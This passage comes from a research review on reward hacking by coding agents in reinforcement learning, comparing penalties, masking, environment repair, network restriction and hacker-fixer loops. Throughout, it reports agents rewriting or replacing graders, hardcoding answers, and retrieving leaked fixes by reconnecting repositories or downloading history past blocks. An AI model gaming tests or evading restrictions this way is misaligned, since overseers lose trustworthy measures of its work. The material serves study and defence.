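A penalty based on a language model's judgement of the code alone had a similar problem. It held cheating to 0.25%, but the model wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, or about 86 for every real cheat it caught. Pass@8 was 39.2%.

Masking avoids punishing honest work but can remove attempts the model needs to learn from. In 18.2% of groups, the remaining attempts all had the same reward. Hard tasks were affected most because honest solutions to them were rare. In the untreated run, early cheating emerged 2.4 times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

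Dropping a whole task after a single flag did far worse. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of valid solutions, a task with 16 valid solutions has a 56% chance of being removed by mistake. By step 55, this method had removed 251 of the 256 projects, and cheating over the whole run averaged 44.6%.

Repair was less sensitive to false alarms because each patch was checked to ensure that it left the task and its existing tests intact, made the flagged attempt fail, and let known correct solutions pass. If the flagged attempt is correct, a patch should not be able to make it fail while still letting the known correct solutions pass. In the two repair runs in the table, false alarms triggered 448 repair jobs, and the checks rejected every proposed patch.

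This safeguard relies on all correct solutions passing or failing the same tests. OpenAI's example of the unmentioned function name shows that this isn't always true of real tests. In a project where it isn't true, a patch could block a correct solution that differs from the known ones.

### Which repairs are restrictions

The success of repair only partly supports restricting actions, because some repairs changed what earned a reward. Lu and colleagues let the repair model use seven kinds of patch.

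| Repair | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Run the tests in a separate process | Access |
| Make the tests and their supporting scripts read-only | Access |
| Move stored answers to a place only the grader can read | Access |
| Delete leftover copies of the answers | Access |
| Remove answers from the program's environment variables | Access |
| Compare results as plain data, and check how many tests ran | Reward |
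| Add tests for inputs that the old tests missed | Reward |

After either of the last two repairs, the agent can still write the same code, but it no longer passes. In seven of the eight kinds of project in the main experiment, the loophole involved something the agent could read or edit, so restrictions were probably the main way of closing it. In the eighth, agents exploited the way the tests compared results, so the reward had to be corrected.

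A further experiment by Lu and colleagues shows that restriction can't fix tests that check too few examples. They took 32 projects where the first six repairs were already in place, but the tests checked only two or three examples. In one task, the examples were 3 and 7, and the right answer for both was 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number of the form 2^k − 1, which passed every test without touching a protected file but is wrong for 15, where the answer is 5.

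Over 60 training steps, the model cheated in 22.3% of attempts. To find these cheats, the researchers generated five new inputs for a task and ran the passing solutions on them. If two solutions disagreed, at least one had to be wrong. The repair model then added tests, with expected answers from a reference solution, and cheating fell to 2.1%. When the repair model had to rely on the original detector, it made only one patch and cheating stayed at 22.2%.

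Reducing cheating did not clearly improve results on the 120 new tasks. Pass@8 was 35.0% with both detectors and 31.7% with no repairs, a difference much smaller than the margins of error.

### Repairs before training and after it

A developer could also try to close the loopholes before training. When Lu and colleagues tried this one project at a time, the repair model fixed only nine of the 256 projects. Cheating averaged 37.2% and Pass@8 was 20.8%, about the same as with no treatment.

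Copying the patches to similar projects raised the number of fixed projects to 192. Cheating fell to 0.05%, as low as with repairs during training, and Pass@8 rose to 41.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from protecting more projects, although repairing during training added another five percentage points to Pass@8.

This result also bears on the argument that restricting actions leads an agent to exploit other loopholes instead. Two kinds of loophole stayed open in the other 64 projects, but the agent cheated only 14 times in those projects during the run. Lu and colleagues suggest that there were too few open projects for cheating to take hold. A longer run might have produced more cheating, since new exploits can appear late in training.

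Lu and colleagues then tested the trained models on 64 tasks with two unfamiliar loopholes, each of which exposed the tests' answers in a new place. The untreated model cheated in 26.2% of attempts, and the model whose projects had received only nine repairs cheated in 29.5%. The models trained with the penalty, with masking or with repairs made during training never cheated. The model had not used these loopholes before reinforcement learning, so the treatments seem to have prevented it from developing a habit of looking for answers.

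On these easier tasks, repair had almost no advantage in honest success, which averaged 51.4% with the penalty, 53.1% with masking and 54.1% with repair and copying. The larger gap in the main test therefore seems to depend on harder tasks, where losing a few honest solutions matters more.

Repair was much less effective on a model that had already learned to cheat. In the training projects, it cut cheating from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but on new tasks with open loopholes, the model still cheated in 85.7% of attempts after 80 steps. Like the agents that lost their masks or filters, the model behaved well only where the restriction applied.

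All of these runs used a small model that submitted its edits in a single turn. Agents that work for hours with databases or outside services have more kinds of access, so a patch that covers one kind may leave others open.

### Experiments in which penalties did well

Penalties look better when detection is accurate. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle and its test were in separate files, and the models could rewrite both, so they could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the numbers or making the test always return "true".

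Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to be cheats. During reinforcement learning, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to cheat in 96% of its answers. Khalifa and colleagues retrained it with a penalty p for cheating, so that the reward was 1 for an honest solution, 1 − p for a cheat and 0 for a failure.

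Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. Even a detected cheat received a higher reward than a failure. With a penalty of 0.25, a cheat that is certain to work gets a reward of 0.75, so an honest attempt has a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold falls to 25%.

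Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating but also damaged honest performance. With the stricter wording, the model stopped solving puzzles. Removing the cheats from the examples before training worked best. The model then almost never cheated and solved about 78% of puzzles.

Cheating was unusually easy to penalise because every cheat changed a file, which a simple comparison of files could detect. Restriction would have been easy for the same reason, since locking the test and the puzzle's numbers would have blocked both exploits. Khalifa and colleagues recommend read-only verifiers but did not include one in the comparison. Training with a penalty may still reduce cheating in other settings where the files are not locked. On two other coding benchmarks, larger penalties during training reduced cheating from 38% to 15% of passing solutions on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

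A small set of experiments from December 2025 compared penalising a loophole with closing it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where its answer could replace the function that graded it. With no treatment, the trained model cheated in about 79% of its answers. When the researchers penalised cheating using a perfectly accurate detector, the model almost never cheated, and it solved more problems than a model trained with the loophole closed. This surprised the researchers, who had no firm explanation for it. Each condition had only three runs, and when the detector was made wrong 10% of the time, cheating took hold in one of the three.

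Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained for longer, with ten runs per condition, and found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalties from realistic, imperfect detectors often failed. They conclude that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the environment.

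## Whether loopholes run out as they are closed

If a ban only sends a learner to the nearest unblocked strategy, a designer who keeps closing loopholes should keep finding new ones. Eurisko's second fleet came from one round of this process. In 2026, several groups ran the process for much longer. Their agents kept training or searching while people or other models closed the loopholes the agents found.

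### Agents that look up the published fix

Many training tasks for coding agents come from real bugs that programmers have already fixed. The agent receives the project as it stood before the fix, and tests check its repair. Version-control software stores a project's history, so the agent's copy can also contain the fix unless someone removes the later versions. An agent that finds the fix can copy it and pass the tests.

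Attempts that use such leaks can earn much of the reward in training. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an early training run in which agents used leaked solutions in 12% of their attempts at one kind of task. Those attempts usually passed, so they made up 43% of the attempts that earned a reward.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents found other routes to the fix after developers closed the obvious leaks. Before training, the developers removed the later history and the project's links to its online original. Later in training, as the model became more capable, some agents reconnected their copy of the project to the online one, and others downloaded the history with general-purpose tools.

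Cutting off network access would have stopped all of this cheating, but agents also needed the network to install packages and read documentation. The developers instead blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a download tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. They inspected agents' runs by hand and concluded that the cheating had effectively stopped. The rule matches the form of a command, so it could miss a download written in an unusual way, and it also blocks some legitimate downloads.

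Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a stricter approach to the same problem. In early experiments, the model looked up fixes online or installed a newer release of the software it was supposed to repair. The developers therefore cut the tasks off from the network and kept local copies of the packages needed for legitimate solutions. They also removed later version history, build logs and leftover compiled files.

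A separate "hack agent" then searched the prepared environments for remaining leaks and found many that had never appeared in training. The developers closed them and ran the agent again, and it repeatedly found more. They stopped when it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

During training, the share of attempts that Xiaomi confirmed as cheating stayed below 2%. Restriction alone doesn't explain this, because Xiaomi had already trained the model on examples of corrected cheating, and a grader set the reward for confirmed cheats to zero.

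### Scores when access is closed

Closing leaks in a benchmark shows how much of a model's score depended on them. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), a study by the coding-tools company Cursor, compared scores with open and restricted access. In the restricted version, agents saw no project history and could use the network only to download packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Restricted access |
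|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The older Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points, so the newer model gained far more from open access.

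Another model reviewed 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro and classified 63% of the successful repairs as copies of the known fix. If the agent had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73%, which suggests that the agent often looked up answers to problems it could have solved itself.

The drop in score is a rough measure of cheating. It may overstate cheating, because the restrictions also blocked documentation and other honest uses of the web. It may also understate it, because agents could still download packages, and Xiaomi's model had found fixes in newer releases of a package. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the instructions, as agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

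In a later study, *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether agents stop looking for answers once there are none to find. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects and ran each task three times. The agents could read files but not change them. They had no network access, and the project history contained nothing later than the bug.

Nearly every model still searched for the answer. Agents usually tried to solve the problem honestly first. When they got stuck, they searched the project history for later versions, then the version-control system's internal storage, and then the whole disk. They searched most on the hardest tasks. Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers, but the study did not test this.

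Closing access therefore prevented the cheating but did not remove the agent's tendency to try it. Such an agent is likely to use the next leak a developer overlooks. The model that had already learned to cheat did this in Lu and colleagues' repair experiment.

The two studies got different results for Claude Opus 4.8. Cursor used an auditing model and found Opus looking up fixes online in 57% of its runs. Gui saw suspicious behavior on only one task, where Opus checked the installed packages, probably as an ordinary part of the work. The tasks, instructions and permissions all differed between the studies, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

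### A hundred rounds of written rules

All repository leaks lead to a copy of the fix. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies the more open-ended case of a model looking for loopholes in regulations.

The model plays someone who is subject to a set of rules, such as an airline passenger who earns a point for every dollar saved on a ticket. It writes a plan in ordinary language. A second model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. When a plan exploits a loophole, a model writes a new rule against it, which becomes part of the instructions for the next round. A plan that breaks any rule earns no reward, but the formula for the score never changes.

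Many of the simulations use real regulations with their later amendments removed, so the researchers can check whether the model rediscovers loopholes that lawmakers eventually closed. In ten rounds of training, it found loopholes matching 61% of the real amendments. Liu and colleagues then extended training to 100 rounds in five simulations.

| Regulation | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score | Plans allowed in the last round |
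|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The model kept finding more loopholes until the end, but no simulation reached a new best score after round 50, and three peaked in the first dozen or so rounds. So the rules did reduce what the model could gain.

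Liu and colleagues explain that many of the new rules addressed the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism. In the drug-patent and credit-card simulations, later plans used the same trick, adapted to comply with the new rules. This is very close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

The counts probably overstate how many different tricks the model found. The paper's table lists "unique" loopholes without defining the term. For other measurements, Liu and colleagues discarded a plan if its text scored above 0.9 in similarity to an earlier plan, but they do not say whether they applied this test to the loopholes in the table. Even if they did, two differently worded plans could rely on the same trick and both count as new. One plan can also contain several tricks, as in the shorter airline run, where a single plan matched nine of the ten real amendments.

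In four of the five simulations, every plan in the final round broke a rule (last column of the table). Usable loopholes may have become hard to find, or the rules may have become so strict that ordinary plans failed too. The procedure did not check whether an honest plan would still pass. Each round also produced only six plans, so the 17% for airline tickets is a single plan.

Larger penalties did not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues made the penalties in the score up to 20 times larger, including the points lost when a platform suspends an account. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones. A plan that avoids the penalised outcome loses no points, however large the penalty is.

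### Repairing a grader again and again

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for repairing the scripts that grade agents' work, so it corrects the reward and leaves the agents' access unchanged. In each round, one model tries to pass the grader without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model patches the grader, and the patch takes effect only if an honest solution still passes. The process stops if the first model fails three times in a row.

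They first tried this on the 100 first-level tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors. Gemini 3 Flash attacked the tasks' shared grader while it was being repaired, and two stronger models then attacked the repaired grader 49 times each. In some versions of the experiment, Gemini 3 Flash could read the grader's code, and in some, repairs made for one task also applied to the others.

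| Version of the repair process | When the attacker ran out of exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro's success | Claude Opus 4.7's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | – | 76% | 61% |
| Grader hidden, repairs not shared | Round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| Grader hidden, repairs shared | Round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Grader visible, repairs not shared | Round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Grader visible, repairs shared | Not within 14 rounds | 0% | 0% |

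The process that ran out of exploits first stopped after two rounds and produced the worst grader. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated against it as successfully as before. In the last version, the attacker was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended, but neither stronger model succeeded against the grader from round 8 onwards. A grader can therefore become safe against particular attackers before its loopholes run out.

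The patches also made the final grader reject every honest solution from the two stronger models. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had checked each patch against one reference solution, which did not use the standard method that the task instructions recommend. After a model relaxed the faulty defences, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still stopped all the attacks.

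Results were weaker on a more varied set of 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating fell from 39% to 17%, or from 50% to 39% when given hints about known exploits. The share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. One task, which asked the agent to delete a file securely, could not be repaired this way because a secure deletion looked the same as an ordinary one in the test environment.

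### What makes loopholes easier to close

Xiaomi's hack agent found many leaks over repeated rounds, and the attacker on KernelBench never ran out of exploits. It is therefore not quite right to conclude from these cases that closing leaks works when they are few and easy to list. Closing them does seem to fail when the rules are open-ended text.

The number of loopholes seems to matter less than how many one measure can close. Isolating a task from the network removes every online route to the fix, including routes nobody has thought of. On KernelBench, running the agent's code separately from the reference code blocked a family of tricks, and one repair could protect all 100 tasks. The tasks in Terminal Bench were varied and had less in common, so each repair covered less. The Qwen Team had to keep network access and describe the commands it wanted to block, so its restriction was more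 like a written rule.

The evidence about open-ended text is harder to interpret because the regulation experiment also kept a flawed reward. The airline passenger earns points for any saving, so after the airline bans one trick, every other trick that lowers the fare still earns points. A coding agent that can't reach the published fix has less to gain from cheating, since usually the only way left to pass is to repair the bug. The same written rules might have worked better in the regulation experiment if the reward had been better designed.

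Researchers could use the simulation to separate the two explanations. It already translates every plan into actions from a fixed list, so they could delete an action from the list instead of writing a rule about it. The flawed score would be the more likely cause if loopholes kept appearing at the same rate, and the written rules would be the more likely cause if loopholes became much rarer.

Real regulation gives some reason to doubt that written rules ever close every loophole. Liu and colleagues trace the history of US rules on generic drugs. A 2003 law closed one way for drug companies to delay competitors, a 2013 court ruling restricted another, and bills against several more had still not passed in 2026.

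### What a search that finds nothing can show

A failed search is evidence about a particular attacker making a limited number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of finding an exploit, then

> chance that n attempts all fail = (1 − p)^n

An attacker that succeeds 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. Stopping after three failures therefore gives only weak evidence that a grader is safe. Even 49 failures out of 49, as on KernelBench, are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%.

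Training makes far more attempts than most searches for loopholes do. Xiaomi's model made about 25,000 attempts in each training step. Suppose all its environments shared a loophole that one attempt in 10,000 would find. A search of 300 attempts would miss it 97% of the time, but a single training step would find it two or three times on average. If no detector caught those attempts, training would make the exploit more common.

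A search can make up for this by giving the attacker an advantage. On KernelBench, letting a weaker model read the grader's code led to repairs that stopped two stronger models that couldn't read it. Xiaomi gave its hack agent examples of known exploits, but the agent may still have missed a great deal. Gui cites a post by the testing company Vals AI titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If the hack agent had cleared those tasks, its final result of no exploits was badly wrong.

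A model that shows little sign of cheating in one setting may also cheat often in another. Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing when Cursor closed its access, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode.
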